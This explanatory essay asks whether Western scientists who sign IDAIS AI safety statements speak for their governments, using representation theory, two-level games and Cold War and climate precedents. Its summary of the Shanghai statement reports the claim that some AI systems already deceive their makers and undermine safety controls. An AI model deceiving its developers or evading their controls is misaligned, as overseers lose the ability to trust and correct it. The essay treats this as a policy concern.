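# Western scientists' AI safety statements and their governments' policies since 2025

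## What the scientists' statements are, and what it means to represent a government

Since 2023, AI scientists from Western countries and China have asked governments for international limits on dangerous AI in a series of joint statements. The Western signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels described one 2024 statement as "the first-ever consensus among leading scientists from both East and West" on how to regulate AI. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting behind that statement. An international agreement may be close if the Western signers speak for their governments, but the statements show much less if the signers speak only for themselves.

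In April 2026 some of these scientists met at the Royal Society in London and asked states, particularly the US and China, to act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua AIR, a Beijing research institute whose founding dean took part, published the full text in a notice, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Two months earlier the US had voted against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI. Only Paraguay joined it, while 117 countries voted in favour, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Newsday reported that the supporters included US allies in Europe.

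The two events do not flatly contradict each other. The US representative objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, and a government can hold that view and still make a deal with Beijing over cyberattacks. But the events raise the question of whom the American scientists in London were speaking for.

### Consensus statements and unofficial diplomacy

A consensus statement is a short text of findings and demands that participants in an expert meeting or a campaign jointly sign. The best-known example, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, came from a campaign. Its single sentence says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a non-profit in San Francisco, kept it short to open discussion and to make it common knowledge how many experts took the worst risks seriously.

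Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Chinese signatories included Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the US House of Representatives, also signed, but one congressman cannot commit the House to anything, and the sentence contains no measure for the House to adopt.

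Other statements come from Track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings of experts from different countries who do not negotiate for their governments. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981. He defined Track II as "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations" aimed at helping to resolve their conflict (quoted in Fraser 2012, *Track Two Diplomacy*). Track I is official diplomacy. Track 1.5 falls between the two and involves officials acting in a private capacity, or people outside government acting under something close to instructions from their governments.

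According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), neither Track 1.5 nor Track II talks carry official weight. Most participants in Track II know their government's position, but the purpose of the talks is to let them speak without having to defend it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes Track II on AI as a place for issues that governments may be "unable or unwilling to discuss in public". Participants also vary widely in how close they are to government. *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* describes a range from people with no part in official life, through confidants of governments, to serving officials. Readers therefore can't tell much about whose views participants brought to a meeting just from knowing it was "Track II".

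For such talks to affect policy, someone has to carry the results to officials, a step specialists call "transfer". Fraser notes that this has a risk, because a dialogue that gets too close to governments loses the independence that made it useful. Transfer seems to have happened at least once between the US and China on AI. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a security centre at Tsinghua University have brought experts together on AI and national security since 2019. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, their talks helped prepare the official US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

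Signing in a personal capacity means signing as an individual, without instructions from an employer or a government. People can also serve this way in posts that governments gave them. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted to appoint 40 new panel members. After the vote, the representative of Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and others, addressed them as "serving in their personal capacity", meaning that they did not speak for any state.

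### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The longest-running series of East-West statements is from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Bengio, of the Université de Montréal; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua; Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran the event with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts policy conferences. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI's announcement, lists "inform intergovernmental processes" among the aims. The founders wanted to influence governments but did not say that they spoke for any.

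Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked on the first meeting and later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. The forum began as a project inside FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

| Meeting | Date and place | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
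| Oxford | October 2023, Ditchley Park | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | March 2024, Aman Summer Palace | "Red lines", such as a ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously |
| Venice | September 2024, Casa dei Tre Oci | AI safety as a "global public good"; emergency preparedness and verification |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their makers or escape control |
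| London | April 2026, Royal Society | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors |

Local partners have changed with the venue. The Berggruen Institute hosted the Venice meeting, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped run the Shanghai meeting, and Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-organised the London meeting.

IDAIS lists each signer's post but does not state in what capacity they signed. Most signers are academics, but a few are harder to classify. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, was assistant chief executive of the Singaporean government's media and technology regulator. On a strict reading of USIP's definitions, Ong's presence made the Venice meeting Track 1.5. Track II still seems the right label for the series, since IDAIS mentions no participant with a mandate to negotiate.

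The statements have a clearer record of reaching Chinese officials than American ones. In Beijing the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" by IDAIS's account, and in Shanghai they again took their statement to senior officials. In Venice their audience was policymakers and experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. IDAIS's accounts of these meetings name no serving American official. Zhang, an IDAIS founder, said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' own publicity, that many governments, including China's, have used the statements as references in making policy. This may well be true of China, but the remark includes no example of a measure that any government took as a result.

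### Three senses of "representing"

Discussions of political representation usually start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin's broadest definition of representing is to "make present again", which means that a representative makes absent people present where decisions are made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the four views that Pitkin distinguished. On the formalistic view, the test is how representatives got their position and whether anyone can punish them for misusing it. On the descriptive view, it is how closely they resemble the people they represent. On the symbolic view, it is whether those people accept them, and on the substantive view, it is whether they advance those people's interests.

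Two of these views bear directly on the scientists' statements.

*Authorised representation*, which follows the formalistic view, means speaking for a government under a mandate from it. The US delegates who agreed to a summit declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023 had such a mandate. A letter of appointment, a place on an official delegation or a set of instructions can be evidence of one. Another sign is whether the government can act against a speaker who goes too far. It can recall a diplomat who concedes too much, but it has no comparable power over a professor who signs a statement in Venice.

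*Descriptive representation* here means holding views typical of a group. Pitkin's definition also includes shared experiences and interests, but only opinions matter for the statements. Russell would represent American AI researchers in this sense if most of them, asked about red lines for AI, gave roughly the same answers as he would. Surveys can show this for researchers, but officials rarely answer surveys, so the evidence for them has to come from what they write, how they vote and what their agencies do. Someone can be typical of one group and far from typical of another, so a claim of descriptive representation is meaningless unless it specifies the group.

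Another idea, *predictive value*, is not in Pitkin because it concerns evidence more than representation. It is how much an observer can learn from a signature about what the signer's government will later accept. For example, American scientists signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and an observer might ask whether that made Washington any more likely to one day accept a ban on AI that helps to build weapons of mass destruction. The way to test this is to compare the chance that a government adopts a measure when its scientists have signed for it with the chance when they have not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington adopts one in ten of the proposals on AI risk that no prominent scientist has signed. The signatures have no predictive value if it also adopts one in ten of the signed proposals, however eminent the signers, but a good deal if it adopts four in ten.

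Scientists' statements can help predict government policy even if no government has authorized the scientists to speak for it. Gardels compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War began to meet in 1957. The Nobel committee credited Pugwash with laying groundwork for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and several later treaties. If that is right, an observer in 1957 could have learned something from the scientists about what governments would accept six years later, partly because the scientists persuaded those governments. But one success is weak evidence. People remember Pugwash because treaties followed, and a fair count would have to include the dialogues that produced no results.

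Timing is another difficulty. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang met in 2023, when Joe Biden was president, and again in 2026 under Donald Trump. They called for international action both times, although American policy changed a great deal in between. Because their call stayed the same, it could not have predicted that change, though it might still help predict where policy will settle in the long run.

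Some signers might answer that they mean something else by representation. They may see themselves as acting in the public's interest, perhaps against the current government's wishes, which fits Pitkin's substantive view. Political theorists take such claims seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes charities, companies and international networks that speak for citizens without being elected or holding public office. Whether the scientists serve the public's interest depends largely on how dangerous AI is, and we could answer that without learning anything about what Washington will sign.

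The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld goes further and holds that people become representatives when the relevant audience accepts them as such. On that account, a Chinese official who believes a Berkeley professor speaks for the United States makes the professor a representative, at least in that meeting, even if the US government disagrees or doesn't know. This is probably the most troublesome case for judging how much East and West agree, since the audience would be relying on a mandate that does not exist.

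### The baseline of 2023 and 2024

At first it was easy to mistake the scientists' statements for their governments' positions, because for a little over a year the two groups used much the same language. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the US and China, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. They warned that "substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". The scientists who met in Beijing four months later also named misuse and loss of control, but while the governments had described the potential harm only as "catastrophic", the scientists wrote of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

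*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes both texts in a single list, described as "joint statements including representatives from the United States and China". It mentions that some of the statements came from summits and others from Track II dialogues, but it uses "representatives" for both delegates sent by governments and professors invited by other professors.

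As a result of the summit, Britain and the US set up the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Giulia Torchio (2025) points out in *The Paris Summit* that the institutes could inform regulation but could not strictly regulate. The summit also produced plans for an international scientific report on AI risks, chaired by Bengio. This gave one of the most prominent Western signatories an official but narrow mandate. Bengio was to summarise the science, and had no authority to say what any government would do about it.

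At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU pledged to establish safety institutes and link them in a network. Nine countries and the European Commission launched the network that November, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations". China attended the Seoul summit but did not join the governments' commitments. Sixteen companies promised at the summit to test their models for dangers and, before the next summit in February 2025, to publish plans for handling severe risks. They faced no legal penalty for failing. When the deadline passed, a civil society tracker that the ITU cites found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

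The US and Chinese governments also dealt with each other directly. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) recounts that both supported a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024 and, besides the Geneva talks, agreed to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and the nuclear agreement was a political commitment between two presidents, not a treaty.

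Very little of this was law. The main exception in the US was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies training the largest models to report the training and their safety test results to the government. The order bound the companies, but a president can easily cancel a predecessor's order, and Trump cancelled this one on the first day of his new term in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, was much harder to undo.

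Even at its height, the alignment between scientists and governments was mostly in vocabulary and research. The scientists in Beijing wanted governments to ban certain kinds of AI system. The governments at Bletchley and Seoul had agreed that there were risks and that somebody should study them, which committed them to little when politics changed. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the US and Britain both declined to sign the final statement. Torchio reports that the American delegation objected to its references to existential risk and to a role for the UN.

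## Why agreement among invited experts is weak evidence of agreement between states

Scientists can sign a joint statement without anyone's approval at home, but governments can rarely make agreements that way. Putnam (1988) based a theory of negotiation on this constraint in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*. He describes national leaders as playing at two tables at once. Foreign leaders sit at one, and legislators, ministries, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the other. A leader who fails to satisfy the domestic table may lose office.

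### The two-level game

Putnam called the bargaining between negotiators Level I and the decision at home Level II. A country's "win-set" is the set of all Level I agreements that would gain enough support at Level II in a yes-or-no vote. Two governments can make a deal only where their win-sets overlap.

Ratification, for Putnam, includes any decision at home that a deal needs in order to take effect, even without a formal vote, so a trade union that refuses to cooperate can defeat an agreement just as 34 senators can. A negotiator may therefore promise in good faith and fail to deliver, which Putnam called "involuntary defection". In the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress would not ratify the change. Fear of such failures can also stop a deal before anyone signs it. In the mid-1980s, the Germans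 held back from economic coordination partly because they doubted that Reagan could win enough political support at home for a smaller budget deficit.

Scientists at an IDAIS meeting need only each other's agreement, while governments also need acceptance at home, so the scientists can settle on terms that neither government could adopt. Suppose proposals are ranked from 0, no limits on AI, to 10, a complete halt to its development, and Washington could get anything up to 2 accepted at home, and Beijing anything up to 4. If scientists from both countries agree on 7, their governments can't follow them. The governments could still agree on 2, but an observer couldn't learn that from the scientists' statement.

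The scientists may well accept a wider range of deals than officials would. Putnam argued that the less people at Level II, the domestic side of a negotiation, lose without a deal, the smaller their win-set, the range of deals they would approve. A scientist who thinks uncontrolled AI could kill everyone will accept almost any workable limit. An official who thinks that unlikely, and worries more about falling behind China, will accept few, even if the two agree on every technical fact. Putnam expected self-sufficient countries such as the US to make fewer agreements in general, because most of their citizens lose little when talks fail.

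Putnam also observed that the group that cares most about an issue tends to hold the most extreme position on it. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. A government that let each department set its own terms would almost certainly produce a package that other countries could not ratify. People who travel across the world to discuss AI catastrophe are among those who care most about it, so they may agree with each other much more easily than with their own governments.

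States can still reach agreement. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised extra spending and tax cuts worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and President Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices. The governments kept nearly all of these promises. Putnam argued that this was possible because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the other governments were asking for. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, for example, "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured.

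Domestic division can make an international agreement easier to reach. Suppose 45 percent of the people with influence over the decision would accept only deal A, another 45 percent would accept only deal B, and the remaining 10 percent would accept either. Both deals can pass, with 55 percent each. If 90 percent would accept only A, then only A can pass. The most useful evidence about an AI agreement would therefore be officials inside each government who want it and are short of allies. A list of professors doesn't show whether such officials exist.

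Foreign governments may also not know whether a country's experts share its government's views. At Bonn, the negotiators were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics, even though they had embassies to advise them. An official in Beijing trying to infer American intentions from a scientists' statement has a harder task than those negotiators did.

### An illustrative calculation

An expert's signature can be weak evidence of what a government will accept, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, before any scientist signs anything, there is a 0.30 chance that a government will accept a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission. The organisers of a meeting invite experts who are sympathetic to such a ban. These experts would sign with probability 0.95 if the government is going to accept the ban and 0.90 if it is not, since they may be a little more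 willing to sign when officials seem receptive.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of acceptance once the experts have signed:

(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 ÷ 0.915 ≈ 0.31

The signatures changed the estimated chance of acceptance by about one percentage point. Suppose instead that the signers needed official clearance, and that they would get it and sign with probability 0.60 if the government is going to accept the demand and 0.10 if it is not. The same formula then gives a chance of acceptance of 0.18 ÷ 0.25, or 0.72.

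| Illustrative figures | Sympathetic experts | Officially cleared signers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of signing if the government will accept | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Chance of signing if it will not | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance of acceptance after they sign | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Chance of acceptance after they refuse | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Chance that two independent governments both accept, after both sides' experts sign | 0.10 | 0.52 |

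The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the two chances of signing, which is about 1.06 for the sympathetic experts and 6 for the cleared signers.

If the sympathetic experts refused to sign, the chance of acceptance would fall from 0.30 to 0.18, a much larger change than their signatures produced. If even supporters of limits on AI won't sign a demand, something is probably wrong with it. So the demands a meeting drops during drafting may be more informative than the ones it publishes, though outsiders seldom see them.

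Adding names to a statement strengthens the evidence less than it seems to. If ten sympathetic experts signed and each signature were a separate piece of evidence, the chance would rise to about 0.42. But organisers invite the ten for much the same reasons, so someone who knows that one of them signed can guess that the others did. If their decisions always coincide, ten signatures provide no more evidence than one. An unexpected signer would add more. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) describes a similar asymmetry among American presidents, in which doves face a "credibility gap" when they advocate arms reductions and can overcome it by winning the endorsement of informed legislators. By the same reasoning, a signature from one well-known opponent of AI regulation might be stronger evidence than signatures from several more supporters.

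An agreement between two states requires both governments to accept it. If each government starts with a 0.30 chance of accepting, and sympathetic experts on both sides sign a statement, each chance rises only to 0.31. If the two decisions are independent, the joint chance is then 0.31 × 0.31, or about 0.10, compared with 0.09 without the statement. If only one country's scientists needed official clearance to sign, that government's chance would be 0.72, and the joint chance would be 0.72 × 0.31, or about 0.22. The statement would then be fairly good evidence that one government would accept, but almost no evidence about the other.

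Governments' decisions are rarely independent, though. Each may accept limits only if the other does, or the same accident may frighten both. Suppose Beijing and Washington each have a 0.31 chance of accepting, but Beijing's acceptance would raise Washington's chance to 0.60. The joint chance is then 0.31 × 0.60, or about 0.19. If the two always moved together, it would be 0.31, the maximum. Rivalry could instead lower the joint chance to about 0.03, if Americans took Beijing's acceptance as a sign that the deal favoured China and Washington's chance fell to 0.10. How the governments' decisions are linked can therefore matter far more than the experts' signatures, which give little evidence of what that link is.

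Nobody has measured the real probabilities, and they surely differ between signers. Someone who advises ministers every week probably falls between the two columns. The calculation also assumes that each government's answer is already more or less fixed and that the scientists only reveal it.

### How experts can change what governments want

Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, argued that governments often don't know what their interests are on technical problems. For example, a minister in the 1980s could not work out from the national interest alone what to do about possible damage to the ozone layer. Somebody had to explain what was causing the damage and what each course of action would lead to, and whoever explained this helped decide what the minister wanted.

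Haas defined "epistemic communities" as networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share certain values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a common policy project. A shared profession is not enough, so in Haas's example Keynesian economists could form an epistemic community, but economists as a whole do not. Similarly, AI researchers are a profession, and the scientists behind the joint statements might be an epistemic community within it. Haas also expected such a community to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined its beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on lobbying.

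The theory sets demanding conditions for experts to influence policy. Leaders must be uncertain, and it often takes a crisis or shock to make them realise how little they understand. Experts have most influence when officials are regulating a subject for the first time and have no strong views about it. They also need to agree with one another, since politics tends to settle the matter when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions. Finally, members of the community must win posts in ministries, regulators or international secretariats, because their ideas need support from people with some power. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) added the hypothesis that more cohesive communities have more influence.

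Even then, Haas thought that the distribution of power among states limits what experts can achieve. A study in the same journal issue, about the economists who helped plan the post-war monetary order, suggested that expert agreement prevailed only on questions somewhat removed from everyday politics. Leaders may also consult experts to justify decisions they have already made, or to defend a policy of waiting.

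The experts Haas describes raise the 0.30 itself in the calculation. A statement that is almost no evidence of a government's present position could still be an early step towards changing it. There is a lot of uncertainty about AI, and most governments are regulating it for the first time. But Haas describes leaders who are unsure of their own interests, and a government that has already decided that AI is a race it must win does not fit that description.

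If Haas is right, disagreement between scientists and their government should end as officials learn. Putnam's theory suggests that it will last until domestic politics changes, whatever the scientists say.

### Missile defence in the 1980s

Arms control was one of the successes that inspired Haas's theory. Cross recounts the political scientist Emanuel Adler's argument that a community of American experts persuaded governments to limit missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The experts reasoned that a country with good missile defences might be tempted to strike first. In March 1983 President Reagan challenged that reasoning by announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down missiles partly with weapons in space.

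Many leading American physicists said the plan would not work and would speed up the arms race. Thousands of academic scientists pledged to refuse its research money. In 1987 an American Physical Society study group found that it would take a decade or more of research just to learn whether beam weapons could work.

Reagan also had scientific support. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative*, notes that a 1982 letter from Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, helped spark the president's interest. The White House listened to other scientists when their advice suited it. In March 1986 physicists from a National Academy of Sciences committee told the State Department that SDI technology would make poor offensive weapons. Six months later, at the Reykjavik summit, Reagan made much the same argument to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. One of the physicists, Richard Garwin,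 was a prominent critic of SDI, but his wider objections had no such success.

Reagan refused any deal that would limit SDI testing or deployment. The programme still lost momentum, mainly because of resistance inside the Pentagon. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that SDI go through the normal process for buying weapons, and by 1988 the reviewers had returned it to laboratory research. The Clinton administration closed the SDI office in 1993, ten years after Reagan's speech, and had its successor work mostly on defences against shorter-range missiles. But the US left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile shield with interceptors in space.

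Soviet scientists had much the same doubts about SDI as their American colleagues. They told their leaders that it would be hugely expensive and that decoys or faster-burning rockets could probably defeat it. According to Physics Today's *How Gorbachev and Velikhov slowed the nuclear arms race* (2009), Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had led an early study of SDI for the Soviet military, urged Gorbachev in 1985 to find an "asymmetrical" response instead of building a Soviet version. Velikhov had unusual access to Soviet leaders. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, the physicist Roald Sagdeev recalled that Velikhov had encouraged Gorbachev's predecessor to sign letters to Garwin and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

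The scientists' access did not change policy quickly. The ministry that built Soviet missiles wanted a space programme to match the American one, and parts of the military feared that SDI's lasers could strike targets on the ground. Soviet negotiators therefore kept demanding limits on SDI as a condition for other agreements. They dropped the condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in early 1987, and for talks on long-range missiles only in 1989. Official policy took about four to six years from Reagan's speech to follow the scientists' advice that SDI was not worth such a fight.

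Scholars disagree about how much credit the scientists deserve. Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) found that an international community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on missile defence and nuclear testing. Evangelista's 1999 book, *Unarmed Forces*, traced such influence from the Khrushchev era onwards, through groups that included Pugwash and an international association of physicians. In a favourable review of the book, Abrams (2001) wrote that Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear tests was "at least in part" the work of these networks. Risse-Kappen's *Ideas do not float freely* (1994) also traced some of the new Soviet thinking on security to Western experts, but stressed that domestic structures affected which ideas took hold.

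Westwick is more cautious and doubts the popular story that one physicist, Andrei Sakharov, turned national policy around by changing Gorbachev's mind with a speech in February 1987, a few weeks after returning from internal exile. Westwick points out that Gorbachev had a freer hand only after clearing out the Defence Ministry in 1987 and reshaping the Politburo in 1988. The two accounts are broadly compatible. The scientists seem to have supplied the argument, and Gorbachev acted on it when domestic politics allowed. Haas would then better explain the content of the new policy, and Putnam its timing.

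The contrast between the Soviet and American governments is more important for interpreting AI statements. American and Soviet scientists said similar things about SDI in the same years, often to each other. The Soviet government gradually accepted their view, while the American government resisted it for as long as Reagan was in office. Haas's conditions help explain the difference. Gorbachev was new, open to fresh ideas and surrounded by advisers with official posts, whereas Reagan had made up his mind and could point to experts who agreed with him. Someone who looked only at what the scientists said would have had no reason to expect the two governments to respond differently.

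The Soviet success was also fragile. Evangelista found that after 1989, as the Soviet system opened up, the same activists could argue their case more freely but had less effect on policy. A likely reason is that persuading a few people at the top was no longer enough. If so, scientists may find it harder to enter a closed political system than an open one, but have more influence once they are inside.

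### Climate scientists and the Paris Agreement

Climate policy is a harder test for Haas's argument because the experts agree so widely and have had so long to make their case. The domestic obstacle was visible as early as 1997, when the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries and none for developing ones. The Clinton administration signed such a treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, the following year but never asked the Senate to ratify it.

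President Obama got around this obstacle in 2016 by joining the Paris Agreement on his own authority. He could do so partly because the agreement lets each country choose its own emissions target. In Putnam's terms, he enlarged the American win-set by leaving out the voters hardest to satisfy. The drawback was that a later president could also leave without their approval.

That September, 375 members of the National Academy of Sciences, including 30 Nobel laureates, published an open letter warning that withdrawal would have severe and lasting consequences for the climate and for American credibility. Donald Trump announced the withdrawal the next June. Five months later, his own administration published a scientific assessment that found it "extremely likely" that human activity was the main cause of recent warming. Government scientists had kept their posts and reached the same conclusion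 as their colleagues outside government, but the administration did not reverse its decision.

The US was formally outside the Paris Agreement for only 107 days, because the agreement's rules delayed its exit until 4 November 2020 and it rejoined under President Biden on 19 February 2021. But federal policy had conflicted with the scientists' advice for more than three and a half years, from June 2017 until the 2020 election brought a change of president. Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect a year later, and federal policy still conflicted with the advice in December 2026.

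Haas's theory can accommodate this, since climate policy imposes large costs on powerful industries and American politicians already held firm views on it. But if entrenched politics can always excuse the theory's failures, the theory is of limited use for predicting what a government with entrenched views will do. Putnam's account fits better. Most American climate scientists held the same opinion under Obama, Trump, Biden and Trump again, while the government changed sides three times. The 2016 letter was a much better guide to Biden's policies than to Trump's, and a foreign reader could not have known from its signatures which president to expect.

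Experts agree less about the dangers of AI than about those of climate change, which should weaken AI experts' influence. But a serious AI accident could happen in a day, whereas climate damage builds up over decades, and Haas expected leaders to seek advice after sudden shocks. Scientists who had already agreed on a list of measures would then have it ready to offer.

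## Signature lists: who the Western signatories are and what they ask for

IDAIS publishes the names of its signers, usually with their posts, so readers can check how many of the Western signers are American and how many hold official positions. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 has 32 listed signers. By place of work, 17 are Western and 15 are Chinese.

### Who signed in Shanghai and London

In the counts below, a signer belongs to the country where they work, whatever their nationality, so Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, counts as Western. Country and occupation come from the first post IDAIS lists for each person. Only posts in a national government count as government posts, so Bengio's role as chair of the International AI Safety Report does not count.

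Searches in English and Chinese found no full list of the London signers. Tsinghua AIR names only four of the April 2026 participants, the founders, and two of them, Bengio and Russell, work in the West. The London column therefore covers only those two and can't show the makeup of the whole group.

| Western signatories | Shanghai, July 2025 | London, April 2026 (named participants only) |
|---|---|---|
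| Total | 17 | 2 |
| Country: United States | 6 | 1 |
| Country: Canada | 2 | 1 |
| Country: United Kingdom | 2 | 0 |
| Country: Switzerland | 1 | 0 |
| Country: not stated | 6 | 0 |
| Occupation: university | 8 | 2 |
| Occupation: AI safety non-profit | 5 | 0 |
| Occupation: AI company | 1 | 0 |
| Occupation: not stated | 3 | 0 |
| Serving government post listed | 0 | 0 |
| Former government post listed | 0 | 0 |

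The six signatories known to work in the US are Russell at Berkeley, Gillian Hadfield at Johns Hopkins, Max Tegmark at MIT, Sam Bowman at Anthropic, Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety and Adam Gleave at FAR.AI. Adding all six people in the "not stated" row would bring the US total to 12 of 17. The total is probably lower, since one person in that row, Benjamin Prud'homme, is an executive at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Three others in that row work for the Safe AI Forum, which organised the meeting.

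The zeros for government posts may be undercounts, because signatories don't always list their posts. Dan Baer, for example, signed in Shanghai with no post beside his name. He is very likely the Dan Baer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whose president signed the Venice statement. That Dan Baer was President Obama's ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

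A count of officials based on signatories' listed posts can miss a serving official. Ed Felten signed the Oxford statement in October 2023 as a Princeton professor, and the list omits his seat on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal agency that reviews surveillance programmes. He held that seat until President Trump removed him in January 2025. It gave him no authority over AI policy, so his signature doesn't make the statement an American position.

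No signer of the Oxford, Beijing, Venice or Shanghai statements is listed as holding a current US government post. The closest to serving officials are two signers from Singapore. Ong Chen Hui, a regulator, signed in Venice, and Kwok-Yan Lam, whom IDAIS lists as head of Singapore's AI safety institute, signed in Beijing and Venice. Sana Khareghani, a former head of the British government's Office for AI, signed in Oxford. Several Chinese signers have closer ties to their government than any of the American signers have to theirs.

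The Western signers are also mostly the same people each time. Of the 17 in Shanghai, 14 had signed at least one earlier IDAIS statement, and five (Bengio, Russell, Hadfield, Gleave and Fynn Heide) had signed all three earlier ones. Observers learn very little from a person's fourth signature that they didn't know after the first. The newcomers were Hendrycks, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Maria Eitel. Hendrycks's signature is also unsurprising, since he runs the organisation behind the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*.

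### The best-known names work in Canada

News reports about these statements usually lead with Hinton and Bengio, the only Western Turing Award winners on the Shanghai list. Both work in Canada, Hinton as an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and Bengio at the Université de Montréal. The signatories who give the Western side most of its scientific prestige are therefore based outside the United States, the Western country whose agreement matters most.

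Hinton and Bengio are both based in Canada, so if their signatures were evidence about any government, it would be Canada's. American officials may still listen to them, since Hinton worked at Google for a decade and Bengio's report goes to many governments.

Sorting signatories by workplace is crude, though. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, IDAIS described Hadfield as a University of Toronto professor, and she has since moved to Johns Hopkins. The move changed her from a Canadian signatory to an American one in the count, but it didn't change her views or give her any standing with the US government. The count is useful mainly for showing that "Western scientists" doesn't mean "the American side".

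### What the Shanghai statement asks for

The Shanghai statement is about AI deception. Its signers say that some AI systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' safety controls. According to IDAIS, they ask governments to require developers to prove that advanced models are safe, through evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. They also ask countries to agree on "global verifiable red lines" that AI must never cross, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks, and researchers to develop systems that are safe from the start.

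Some of these requests would be much harder for governments to accept than others. Any government could order safety tests on its own territory now, and few people would object to funding research on safer designs. The red lines would require rival states to accept a common prohibition and let someone verify their compliance. Winning approval for that at what Putnam calls the domestic table would be by far the hardest, because it would limit what a country's own companies could build while relying on inspections or a competitor's honesty. A government could therefore adopt most of the Shanghai text and still reject the red lines, which require agreement with other states.

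### What the London statement asks for

The London statement is more detailed and in some ways more modest. It is mainly about people with no government behind them, from criminal groups to lone individuals, who might use AI to attack computer networks or make dangerous pathogens. In April 2026, the signers predicted that such people would gain some state-level capabilities for cyberattacks within a year, even with very limited means. They thought some damage was already likely, and they expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

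In the English version from Tsinghua AIR, the main demands on governments are:

1. **National testing capacity.** The leading AI countries should each be able to test the most advanced models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and biological misuse.
2. **Testing before release.** Governments and developers should jointly set thresholds of cyber capability. A model that reaches one would have to undergo testing, and its release might have to wait. A "legal compact" should fix these rules, because voluntary promises are not enough.
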